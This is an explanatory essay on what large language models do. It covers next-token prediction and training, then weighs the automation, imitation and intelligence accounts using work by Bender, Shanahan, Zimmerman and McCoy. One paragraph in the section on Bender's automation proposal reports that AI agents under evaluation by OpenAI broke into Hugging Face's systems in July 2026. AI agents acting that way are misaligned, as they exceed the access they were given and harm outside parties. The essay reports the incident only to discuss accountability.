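# What language models do: automation, imitation or intelligence

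## How a language model produces text, and three descriptions of it

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are each built on one. Developers first train the network on a very large body of writing, most of it by people, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. These models now draft letters, translate, write software and produce mathematical proofs.

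People who agree on all of this still disagree about how to describe it. Some call a language model a form of automation, a machine that produces likely text and so takes over work people used to do. Others call it an imitator of human writing, and still others consider what it does a form of intelligence. The disagreement is partly about words, but each description also leads to expectations about what a model will get right, where it will fail and how capable it can become. Researchers can test those expectations, and understanding the tests requires knowing how a model produces text.

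### From a text to the next token

A language model works on numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first converts the text. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. Developers fix the list of all tokens, called the vocabulary, before training. It typically has on the order of 100,000 entries.

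The network replaces each of these numbers with a vector, a long list of values that it has learned for that token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called "attention" mixes information from earlier tokens into the vector of every later one. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sport, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. After the final layer, the network uses the last token's vector to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary.

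A formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. With s for a token's score and T for a setting that engineers call the temperature, the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take the text "The capital of Germany is", an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), and suppose that only three tokens are in the running, with invented scores of 5, 3 and 2. At temperature 1 the exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 7.4. They add up to 175.9, and dividing each by that sum gives 84, 11 and 4 per cent. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every score before the exponential, which widens the gaps, and a temperature of 2 halves every score and narrows them.

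| Candidate token | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | 5 | 84.4% | 98.0% | 62.9% |
| a | 3 | 11.4% | 1.8% | 23.1% |
| located | 2 | 4.2% | 0.2% | 14.0% |

The software around the network then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature 1, it draws "Berlin" in about 84 runs out of 100 and "located" in about four, so the same question can get different answers. The software appends the token to the text, runs the network again on the result, and repeats this until it draws a special end token. In the strict sense, the model is only the function that Liu (2026) describes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, which maps finite sequences of tokens to probability distributions over the vocabulary.

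Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of any longer text. If "Berlin" has a probability of 0.84 and a full stop after it 0.5, the two together have a probability of 0.42. Drawing token by token is therefore statistically the same as drawing a whole document at once, as *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) points out. The paper also proves that if some test can tell a stretch of the model's output from a stretch of real text, there is a way to improve the model's prediction of the next token. A model that predicts single tokens well enough must therefore also get longer stretches right. "It only predicts the next word" is true of the order in which the text appears, but it doesn't limit how far ahead the calculation has to reach. The proof doesn't establish how close any existing model comes to that ideal.

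### What training changes

The scores depend on the network's parameters, billions of adjustable numbers, and training sets these. In pretraining, the first stage, a program runs the network over the training text and compares its probabilities at each position with the token that actually comes next. The loss at that position is

loss = −ln p(actual next token)

With the numbers above, the loss is 0.17 if the next token in the text is "Berlin", 2.17 if it is "a" and 3.17 if it is "located". The program then adjusts all parameters slightly to lower the loss. If the actual token was "located", this pushes the score of "located" up with a weight of 0.96 (one minus its probability) and the scores of "Berlin" and "a" down with weights of 0.84 and 0.11. Over many passages, the average loss is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If the phrase appeared in the corpus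 1,000 times and "Berlin" followed 840 times, the best probability for "Berlin" after exactly that phrase would be 0.84.

For a model fresh from pretraining, "likely" means likely to come next in text of the kind it was trained on. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) builds on this point, arguing that a user who enters "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are most likely to follow that sequence in the public body of English text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer, and so are "little star" after "Twinkle twinkle" and "the Shire" after a sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned to. The first answer rests on a fact about the Moon, the second on a rhyme and the third on a novel, but the training loss treats all three alike.

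Frequencies in the training text cannot determine every prediction, though, because most passages of any length occur there once or never. For those, the network has to extend what it has learned from other passages. Shanahan gives the example of a made-up series in which "brink, brank" leads to "brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy" leads to "spluffy". After "crick, crack" the likely continuation is "cruck", even if nobody has written that line before, because the pattern is common in human text. How general such patterns can become is one of the points in dispute.

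Post-training comes next. Developers train the model on example conversations in which an assistant follows instructions, using the same loss as before and changing only the text. They also have people rate the model's answers, and adjust the parameters to make the preferred kinds of answer more probable. Finally, they use reinforcement learning on tasks that can be checked automatically. The model produces complete attempts at a problem, often with a long run of intermediate "reasoning" tokens before the answer, and an automatic check tests whether the answer is correct or the program passes its tests. If two attempts out of eight pass, the update raises the probability of the tokens in those two and lowers it for the tokens in the other six.

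The model still produces text by computing scores, applying a softmax and drawing a token, but a high score no longer means only that a continuation is likely in the training text. After training on ratings, it also means, in part, that raters would approve of the continuation, and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, that the continuation tends to lead to a result that passes.

Shanahan thought that post-training mattered little. He imagined a pretrained model that is equally likely to produce praise or abuse about a divisive politician, and that after human feedback produces something bland, such as "a well-known politician". He argued that the result is still a model of human text, slightly skewed, as if the developers had added a pile of texts by raters and users to the training data. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, draw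 the opposite conclusion. They argue that a thing's purpose can change if its makers improve it for a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once the manufacturer added colours and moulds. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but there is little evidence that its maker ever reworked it for that purpose, so it remains a product for displacing water. Language models are like Play-Doh in this respect, because developers have optimised them through post-training to answer questions.

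Shanahan wrote his paper when human feedback was the main form of post-training, and his picture of an enlarged training text works well for that form. The picture can be extended to cover automatic checks, but then the model itself writes the added texts and a program selects them, so it is harder to call the result a model of *human* text. The argument of Grzankowski and colleagues shows only what developers may fairly call their product. It doesn't explain what goes on inside the product or settle the dispute among researchers over whether the later training adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

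### The model, the persona and the system

"Language model" has at least three uses, and a sentence that is true under one can be false under another. Shanahan distinguished the bare model from the system in which developers embed it. The bare model is a function from tokens to probabilities and does nothing on its own. Shanahan (2024) later clarified, in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, that two loops turn it into a chatbot. The inner loop draws one token after another until a reply is complete, and the outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the replies.

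The loops alone do not produce a helpful assistant. A pretrained model might continue a question with five more questions, because some texts are lists of questions. In Shanahan's example, the developer therefore puts a hidden preface before the user's words. The preface introduces a conversation between a human and a clever, knowledgeable AI agent and gives a few sample exchanges, so the likely continuation is what such an agent would say. According to *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), this method works partly because dialogue is common in the training data. The assistant the user meets is thus a character in a text, or persona. Post-training makes one persona the default, but instructions can still replace it with another. A description of the persona, such as that it is polite or claims to be a Frenchman, does not necessarily apply to the network that produces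 it, which can also produce a persona with the opposite traits.

A description of the whole system also includes the harness, a layer of ordinary software that developers now put around models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model as the model plus this layer, which composes the prompts, processes the answers, calls outside tools and tracks the state of the task. In the basic loop Liu describes, the model writes a request in a fixed format, say for a literature search. The harness runs the search and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

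Whether a task succeeds can depend on the harness. Liu compares models in their web interface, at the strongest setting, with models inside Rethlas, a harness in which one agent writes a proof and another checks it without seeing how it was produced. On a problem about algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof, while GPT-5.5 in Rethlas gave a correct one after 44 minutes. On a question in combinatorics, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra made only partial progress, while GPT-5.6 Sol in Rethlas found a counterexample in about five hours. These are selected cases, and Liu counts Rethlas among "our" systems. A web interface is also a general-purpose harness, so Liu is comparing two harnesses rather than a bare model and a system. Still, the better result in each case came without a stronger model. Crediting or blaming "the model" for such a result is therefore ambiguous, because it could mean the model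 alone or the model with its harness.

Shanahan applied the same distinction to the word "belief". In 2022 he wrote that the bare model "doesn't 'really' know anything" because all it does is predict sequences. Many readers took him to mean that chatbots are mere predictors and could never have beliefs, a reading he rejected in 2024. His point was about how we use the word. We learn to speak of belief among creatures that can check whether a pot is full and change their minds accordingly. A simple chatbot cannot make such checks. Systems that take in images, fetch web pages, run programs or steer a robot come progressively closer, and the closer they come, the less caution the word needs. Many systems in use today are well beyond the simple chatbot in this respect.

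### What it was trained for, how it works, what it achieves

Even when everyone is talking about the same object, a second source of confusion remains, because people can ask what developers trained a system to do, how the system does it, or what it achieves. For a payroll program, the answers are closely connected because a person wrote the rules to produce the intended result. By contrast, the developers of a language model can state the training goal in one line and know every multiplication that the hardware performs, but, as Keller and Eisenmann stress, nobody can predict from the goal, the data and the architecture which abilities the model will develop, or work out from the multiplications what procedure they add up to.

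Keller and Eisenmann take their scheme from David Marr, who in 1982 proposed studying the brain at three levels: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical system that carries out the procedure. The division here differs a little, since it leaves out the hardware and separates the training goal from the achievement. That separation matters because people in much of the public argument infer the procedure from one or the other. They infer it from the goal when they say "It was trained to predict text, so it only recombines text", and from the achievement when they say "It solved the problem, so it understood the problem". Neither inference is safe, because several procedures, from storing phrases to working out an answer, can lower the same loss, and any of them may produce a correct answer.

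Grzankowski and colleagues make a related point with two imaginary models, one that answers questions about baseball and one that gives advice on baking. Both predict the next token, so next-token prediction cannot explain why the first is bad at advising on whisking eggs. A defender of the plain description can reply that the training data explain it, which seems right for this example. But then the explanation depends on the data as well as the goal. What the network has extracted from the data is a question about procedure, and one can only answer it by examining the network.

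### The three accounts

The word "automation" has a settled meaning in human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) defines it as a device or system that accomplishes, partly or fully, a function that a human operator previously carried out. The definition in the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US aviation authority's design standard, is nearly the same but requires the device to accomplish the function independently. Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. For example, a pilot who no longer steers has to monitor the system that does. The definition doesn't specify how the machine works inside or limit how capable it can be, so it covers a dishwasher and would also cover a machine that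 did everything a mathematician does.

The *automation account* combines this definition with the claim that language models are machines for producing likely word sequences, best described by saying which task someone is automating and for whom. The linguist Emily Bender has proposed replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "automation". The account relies on the training goal and on performance at each task, and covers little of the procedure in between. On this account, we should expect good results where the wanted text resembles much of the training text, and fluent errors where the likely text is false. Success at one task would be no reason to trust the system with the next. Strong performance can count against the claim about likely word sequences, but not against calling the models automation, since a machine of any ability can be automation.

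According to the *imitation account*, a language model reproduces the patterns of human writing, or plays the people and characters found in it. This account also starts from the training goal, which rewards matching what people wrote, but it adds a claim about how the model produces text. Shanahan made that claim about reasoning in 2022, arguing that when a model appears to reason correctly, it does so by mimicking well-formed arguments from its training text or its prompt. If the account is right, a model should show human mistakes as well as human skills, change its behaviour with the character the prompt describes, and have trouble with tasks for which people have left few examples. It is less clear how far imitation limits a model's abilities because, as Shanahan notes, the text comes from an enormous population, so a model of it can draw on expertise that no single writer has.

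The *intelligence account* holds that what a language model does counts as intelligence, either by the standards we apply to people or by a general definition, such as one based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Its defenders rely mainly on what models achieve, though some add evidence about how models work, for instance that a network keeps track of the situation a text describes. If the account is right, we should expect models to solve problems unlike those in their training text and to carry skills over from one field to another. Keller and Eisenmann do not go as far as this, but they reject the usual argument against the account, which is that such a simple training goal can produce only memorised patterns.

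The three descriptions can all be true of the same system when they describe different levels of it. A translation service may run on a network that developers trained to match human text, do work that translators used to do, and meet a standard of intelligence that its testers set beforehand. The descriptions conflict when they describe the same level. If one person says a model adds two numbers by recalling sums from its training text, and another says it has learned a procedure for adding, they cannot both be right about the same sum, and an experiment on the network can help show who is right.

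## The proposal to say "automation" instead of "artificial intelligence"

On 18 October 2023, two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on how to manage the risks of artificial intelligence. The House Science Committee's *Balancing Knowledge and Governance* (2023), the official page of the hearing, lists four witnesses, among them Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington. Bender (2023), in *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender*, called "artificial intelligence" a marketing term that muddies the discussion. She preferred "automation", because it leads people to ask seven questions:

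- What is someone automating?
- Who is automating it, and why?
- Who benefits?
- How well does the automation work for the use in question?
- Who suffers harm, and what recourse do they need?
- Who is accountable for how the system functions?
- Which existing regulations already cover the activity?

Bender then listed six kinds of automation that people sometimes call AI. They are systems that help officials decide on bail, loans or benefits; systems that classify images, text or data about people; recommender systems, such as those behind social media feeds; platforms such as Uber and Amazon Mechanical Turk, which let software call on human labour; systems that convert one format to another, such as speech to text, French to English and English to computer code; and "synthetic media machines" such as ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E.

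The list sorts systems by what they do for people. It includes Uber because the software automates access to drivers' work, even though people do the driving. The same language model belongs to one category when it turns English into code and another when it writes an essay.

Bender also explained to the committee how ChatGPT works. She said its "only task is to repeatedly produce a likely next word", based on a prompt and the word distributions in its training text. Because there is so much of that text, the output can sound plausible on nearly any topic, but nobody vouches for it. Readers supply the meaning themselves, because people make sense of language by imagining the writer's point of view and working out what the writer wanted to convey. Until ChatGPT appeared, they could safely assume that coherent text had a writer.

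She compared this to playing with a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives short stock answers. If someone asks it what to have for lunch, "Signs point to yes" makes no sense, so players soon learn to ask only yes-no questions. Bender argued that ChatGPT users likewise word their prompts so that a likely continuation reads as an answer. Developers also do some of this framing, through the hidden preface to the conversation. Bender was comparing how people relate to the two devices. The comparison doesn't extend to how they work, since the toy's answer has nothing to do with the question, while a language model computes every probability from the prompt.

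The testimony makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that the word "automation" draws attention to the people who build, use and suffer from a system. The second is that a language model only produces likely words.

### Who is automating what, and for whom

Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, discusses Diella, a chatbot that gives Albanians access to government services. The case suits the seven questions well. In September 2025 the country's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions on public tenders to prevent corruption. People who think of Diella as an artificial minister may wonder whether it is more honest than a human one, while those who think of it as automation will ask who set it up, what a losing bidder can do and who answers for a bad award. Bender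 argues that if such decisions are fully mechanical, software can make them, and that if they require judgment, the officials are shirking a duty they were elected to perform. She doesn't consider that a system could exercise better judgment than the officials, though somebody would still have to answer for a bad award.

The questions about accountability are useful because they don't depend on what the machine can do. In the testimony, Bender said that computer programs cannot take responsibility, and that it should always be clear which person or organisation is accountable for harm from their output. She also asked for disclosure of automation, documentation of training data, and recourse for people harmed by a system. Someone who considers language models intelligent can accept all of this, since employers are responsible for the work of intelligent employees.

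It is less clear that changing the word would make responsibility easier to trace. Bender's article cites Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 gave four reasons why responsibility becomes hard to trace once organisations rely on software. Many people work on each system, sellers deny liability in their licences, everyone accepts bugs as normal, and people blame the computer. All four applied to ordinary programs long before ChatGPT, even though people described those programs in plain terms. Talk of thinking machines may well make matters worse, as Bender says, but dropping it would leave the four causes in place.

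Bender also objects that "artificial intelligence" lumps unrelated things together. According to her article, John McCarthy coined the term in a grant proposal for a summer project in 1956, when he and his co-authors needed one name for diverse problems. It now covers systems that predict protein shapes, play chess, match photographs and produce text, and Bender writes that these are all separate and purpose-built. That is true of protein predictors and chess programs but less true of language models, since a single one can translate, program and draft letters. "Automation" also groups together more kinds of things than "artificial intelligence" does, since it includes machines such as dishwashers.

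An incident in July 2026 was harder to fit into the seven questions. Agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın*, the Turkish translation of an article Gebru and Bender wrote for *MIT Technology Review*, cites security experts who blame OpenAI's neglect of basic precautions more than an out-of-control model. That may be the right answer to the question about accountability. The question "What is someone automating?" is harder to answer, because OpenAI had not told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Anyone choosing precautions also needs an estimate of what such agents can do, and the word "automation" doesn't provide one.

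### The octopus on the cable

The claim about mechanism goes back to an argument about what anyone, or anything, could learn from text alone. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the letters stand for "natural language understanding"), begin by defining their terms. Form is any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language:

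M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people want to get across. M contains every pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding an expression means retrieving i given e. If someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns a window in the world that speaker and listener share.

A further relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning s, which stays constant in every context. A speaker chooses an expression whose conventional meaning suits the intent. The listener recovers this meaning, then guesses the intent from the situation and from what the speaker probably has in mind. For example, to understand "Never ask two China trips to the same party", which Bender and Koller take from Herbert Clark, the listener has to work out that a "China trip" is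 a person who recently travelled to China.

The thought experiment applies these definitions. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies very accurately. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

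Small talk may go well, because such messages only have to be coherent. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, but it has noticed that these words appear in the same contexts as "mango" and "nail". It has also noticed that B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends the same reply. A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, an angry bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. To help, the octopus would have to connect words with things, and it fails. In the terms of the definition, it has seen many members of E but none of I, so it has no pairs from which to learn M.

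Bender and Koller draw two conclusions from the story. The first is that a system trained only on form does not understand. This nearly follows from their definition of understanding as reaching something outside language, as *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out. Second, they predict that the octopus's use of language will eventually diverge from that of someone who understands, and that a system trained only on form will fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, also takes the argument to imply that more complicated queries would expose the octopus, and applies it to models such as GPT-4.

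Bender and Koller gave the plea for help with a bear to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots answer such a plea with usable advice. A defender of the octopus argument can fairly say that the octopus had read only two people's messages, while a chatbot's training text includes a great deal about bears. But then how far a model gets would depend on what people have written and how well the model generalises from it, so the octopus story alone could not show where a model must fail.

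### Reference, and traces of the world in text

One reply is that a speaker can refer to things she has never perceived. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), draw on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on its history in a community of speakers, not only on what is in one speaker's head. A student who knows almost nothing about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and has never met anyone who met him, can still talk about him because the name reached her through a chain of speakers that leads back to him. The words in a language model's training text have this kind of history too, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this may be enough for the model's words to refer. If they are right, "coconut" in the octopus's messages may refer to coconuts, even though the octopus could not recognize one.

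This reply only partly answers the octopus argument, because referring to coconuts differs from retrieving what A wants to know about them. A tape recorder also plays back words with long histories, but few people would say it refers to anything. The reply therefore needs to explain what makes a model a user of words rather than a device that passes them on.

Another reply is that text contains some information about the world it describes. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that critics treat "understanding" as a single thing, and that language models can acquire one kind, a grasp of how expressions relate to each other. More recent evidence suggests that these relations are not confined to text. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), networks trained on text, images or sound tend to arrange concepts in a similar geometry, which also appears in recordings of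 neural activity. Training on text alone would then recover some of the relations between the things themselves. Bender and Koller can accept much of this, because even their octopus learns that coconuts and mangoes belong together. A map of similarities still doesn't identify which point stands for coconuts. But it could support a lot of correct talk about them, so this evidence counts more heavily against the prediction about behaviour than against the definition.

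Meaning can be defined more exactly for programming languages. Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs. They imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but without a compiler or any example of what a program returns. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) examines what a learner could work out from assertions, which are statements in the text that reveal, for instance, that two expressions have the same value. It proves that assertions are enough to reproduce such relations of meaning if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. If values can vary with context, the task can become uncomputable. This suggests that text contains more information about meaning than the octopus story implies, but not always enough to recover all of it.

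Since then, developers have used reinforcement learning to reward programs that pass their tests, which supplies the information missing from the Java example. By Bender and Koller's definition, this is a signal about meaning because it connects code with what the code does. Their argument covered systems trained only on string prediction, so it does not apply to most current chatbots. It is harder to say whether human ratings also count as contact with something outside language, but they do provide a crude training signal about whether a reply served the person who read it.

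### A description or a hypothesis

In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which gave the argument its best-known image. The paper is mainly about the costs and risks of ever larger models. It describes a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data, according to probabilities and without reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part, which nobody disputes. The denial of meaning depends on the octopus argument. Experiments can most directly test the claim about stitching, because it describes the procedure that produces the text.

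Bender has kept the same view but described it in different terms. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna also call a chatbot a "synthetic text extruding machine". In the El País interview *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), Bender said that language models only manipulate form and imitate how people use language in many contexts, so her version of the automation account includes much of the imitation account. Her encyclopedia article makes the same point about ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and compares them with ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that followed hand-written rules.

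In a May 2026 post, she clarified that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not a hypothesis. She also granted that models trained on images together with text have a thin kind of understanding. This fits the 2020 definition, because images are outside language and a model can pair words with them. For example, an octopus with a camera on the island might learn to pick out a coconut.

If "repeatedly produces a likely next word" is only a description, no test result can count against it. The encyclopedia article describes chess programs as systems for calculating good next moves, which is true of both a weak program and one that beats the world champion. No game could refute that description, and it doesn't indicate how strong a program is. The phrase about likely words can still be useful as a reminder that no person chose the words, and it helps explain why false statements can be as fluent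 as true ones. But it can't support a conclusion about what models are unable to do. Anyone who says that a model will fail at a task because it only produces likely words is proposing a hypothesis, and test results can count against it.

Bender uses the idea in both ways. In a footnote to the encyclopedia article, she offers it as an "alternative hypothesis" to the claim that language models reason: the system models the distribution of word forms, and the people who test it mistake its output for reasoning. This hypothesis could be false, and the article calls for severe testing of AI systems.

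One detail of the description has also become less accurate. In 2023 Bender tied "likely" to the distributions in the training text, but post-training moves a model's probabilities away from those. Gebru and Bender mention such tuning in their 2026 article. They say the industry is interested in mathematics and programming partly because answers there can be verified, which makes it easier to tune the systems without paying workers to label each output. They still describe the output as likely word sequences, although text that is likely to be a correct proof differs from text that merely resembles proofs.

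### A test with invented languages

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) turn the phrase "stochastic parrot" into a testable hypothesis. Their "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis" is that surface-level patterns, such as which tokens tend to occur together, explain what a model does. To test it, they invented languages whose correct sentences would be very unlikely in ordinary text, then described the rules in English without giving example sentences. A model that follows such rules can't be relying only on what usually comes next.

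The researchers ran GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and two versions of Qwen, one of which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Llama was a base model, meaning it had little training beyond pretraining. Each model produced 50 outputs per rule. To check for memorisation, the researchers searched eight large training corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated contexts.

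One group of tests used pairs of adjacent letters that are rare in English. The models wrote an ordinary story, then an ordinary story with the rare pairs listed in the prompt, and then a story in a new language that the prompt described as built from those pairs. If models merely echoed their prompts, the last two conditions would give similar results. The table gives the median share of rare pairs among all letter pairs in the raw output.

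| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, list in prompt | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen, without reasoning | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 3.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0.03% | 3.0% | 7.6% |
| Llama | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

Qwen's figure with reasoning is low because the reasoning itself is in English. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the share was 62.9 per cent. For Llama, the difference between the last two conditions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23).

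In another group, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb to each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". A stricter version of the rule also required the two verbs to be unrelated in meaning. Nearby verbs in English are usually related, so this requirement goes against a strong pattern. All the models chose less similar pairs of verbs under the stricter rule.

The hardest tests were translations between two invented systems. In one test, the endings "-qw", "-jx" and "-kz" stand for past, present and future in the first system, but for future, past and present in the second. A model that copies "-qw" therefore changes the past to the future. This test had about 15 such constraints, and every model came closer to the answer key than random strings did. The other test had about 17 constraints and used mainly digits and punctuation, so the answer shared no characters with the prompt.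 The median similarity score, where 1 is a match, was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen with reasoning sometimes matched the answer keys exactly.

This is good evidence against the strong hypothesis for the better models. The evidence is weaker for pure next-token predictors, although Zimmerman and colleagues reject the hypothesis for those too. Llama is the closest to a pure next-token predictor, and its results are the poorest. Its success in the translation with letters is weak evidence, because a model can beat random strings by copying pieces of the prompt, and Llama's score fell to zero when the digits removed that shortcut. The story prompts differed in more than the role of the list, and a copying error left one of them with fewer wording variants than planned. The researchers looked only at outputs, so they can't say what inside the network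 produced the correct ones.

Bender could accept all of these results. Zimmerman and colleagues say they are testing what people often take the phrase to imply, and they use "meaning" for the content of an instruction. Bender and Koller use it for a connection to something outside language, and translating one invented system into another involves only language. The study therefore provides evidence about the stitching claim but doesn't address the question of reference.

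If "likely" refers to the training text, as in the testimony, the automation account would have predicted failure on all the rules. It fits the successes only if "likely" means likely given these instructions, but then it can't be used to predict which instructions a model can follow. The imitation account predicts trouble where people have left few examples, which matches the collapse on digits and punctuation. It can explain the other results only if models imitate the general practice of following instructions and not just sentences they have seen. The intelligence account predicts the successes, but it has to explain why GPT-4o, which did well with letters, lost nearly all of its ability when the same kinds of relations had to appear in digits and punctuation.

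## Ciphers and the Tower of Hanoi: tasks that a short program does without error

Zimmerman and colleagues asked whether language models can follow unlikely rules at all. Researchers in an older line of work study how much more often models go wrong when the rule or the answer is unlikely. They use tasks that a program of a few lines completes perfectly, so they can't attribute the mistakes to the difficulty of the task.

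### Predicting errors from the training task

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used a method from biology and cognitive science: predicting where a system will succeed and fail from the problem that shaped it. For example, Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year, should have a good memory for places, and it does beat the scrub jay, which depends less on buried seeds, in tests of spatial memory. Language models are shaped by the problem of predicting the next word of internet text, so McCoy and colleagues expected them to do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the correct answer is likely text, even in tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant.

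Decoding a shift cipher is a task of this kind. The sender moves every letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet, starting again at "a" after "z". With a shift of two, "stay" becomes "uvca". If the letters have numbers from 0 to 25 and the shift is n, the rule for decoding is

plain letter = (cipher letter − n) mod 26

where "mod 26" here means adding 26 to a negative result. The last letter of "uvca" is "a", number 0. Subtracting 2 gives −2, and adding 26 gives 24, which is "y". The rule works equally well for every shift and every message, including nonsense.

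The reason to expect trouble comes from Bayes' rule. The most probable answer, given a coded message, is the one with the highest value of

P(message | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor measures how well the answer fits the code, and the second how likely the answer is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, the fit is zero for every answer except the correct one, so the second factor makes no difference. A neural network usually gives wrong answers some fit too. Suppose the correct answer says that some names "were chanted", and the network gives it a fit of 0.9. It also gives a fit of 0.05 to the same sentence with "changed", which differs by one letter. If "changed" is 100 times as likely in that sentence, the wrong answer scores more than five times as high as the correct one. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 did write that the names "were changed for security reasons" where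 the message said "chanted".

### Likely answers and common shifts

The first version of the study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. To vary the likelihood of the answer, the researchers took sentences from a news service, replaced some words with less likely ones, then shuffled the result. One likely sentence was "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" Its unlikely counterpart was "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the likely sentences and 13 per cent of the unlikely ones.

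The shift mattered even more. People in online forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, and it appears over 100 times as often in internet text as a shift of 12. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages at shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, and fewer than 3 per cent at each of the other 22. It correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" at a shift of 13, but at a shift of 12 it turned the same sentence into "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

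Other tasks gave similar results for GPT-4:

| Task | Likely answer or common version | Unlikely answer or rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a message with a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put a reversed list of words in order | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Translate into Pig Latin, common or rare variant | 42% | 23% |

Language models read tokens rather than letters, so ciphers would be an unfair test if the models couldn't spell their tokens. McCoy and colleagues also gave the models a spelling test, and found that they could spell them.

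The results are strong evidence that likelihood influences the output, as both the automation and imitation accounts predict. "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" is a good example of a fluent error. But likelihood can't be the only influence. GPT-4 decoded 13 per cent of sentences like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" exactly, and it must have used the coded letters to do so, because nobody would arrive at such a sentence by guessing a likely one. Claude 3 also did well at some rare shifts, which suggests that it had a more general way of decoding, although its accuracy was still highest at a shift of 13.

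McCoy and colleagues expect any system that learns from statistics, not only one trained to predict the next word, to do worse on rare tasks. People also do better at tasks they have practised than at similar new ones, and they process likely sentences more easily. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people would be less affected in these tests, because a person who knows the rule for one shift can apply it to any other. They did not test people on the same messages, so the size of any difference is unknown. They claim only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that the tasks are impossible. Asking GPT-4 to write out its steps raised its accuracy on the ciphers, but the effects of likelihood and rarity remained.

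### The effect in later models

OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024, was an early model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. If the errors came from next-word prediction, this training might remove them. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that it greatly reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. On the shift cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely.

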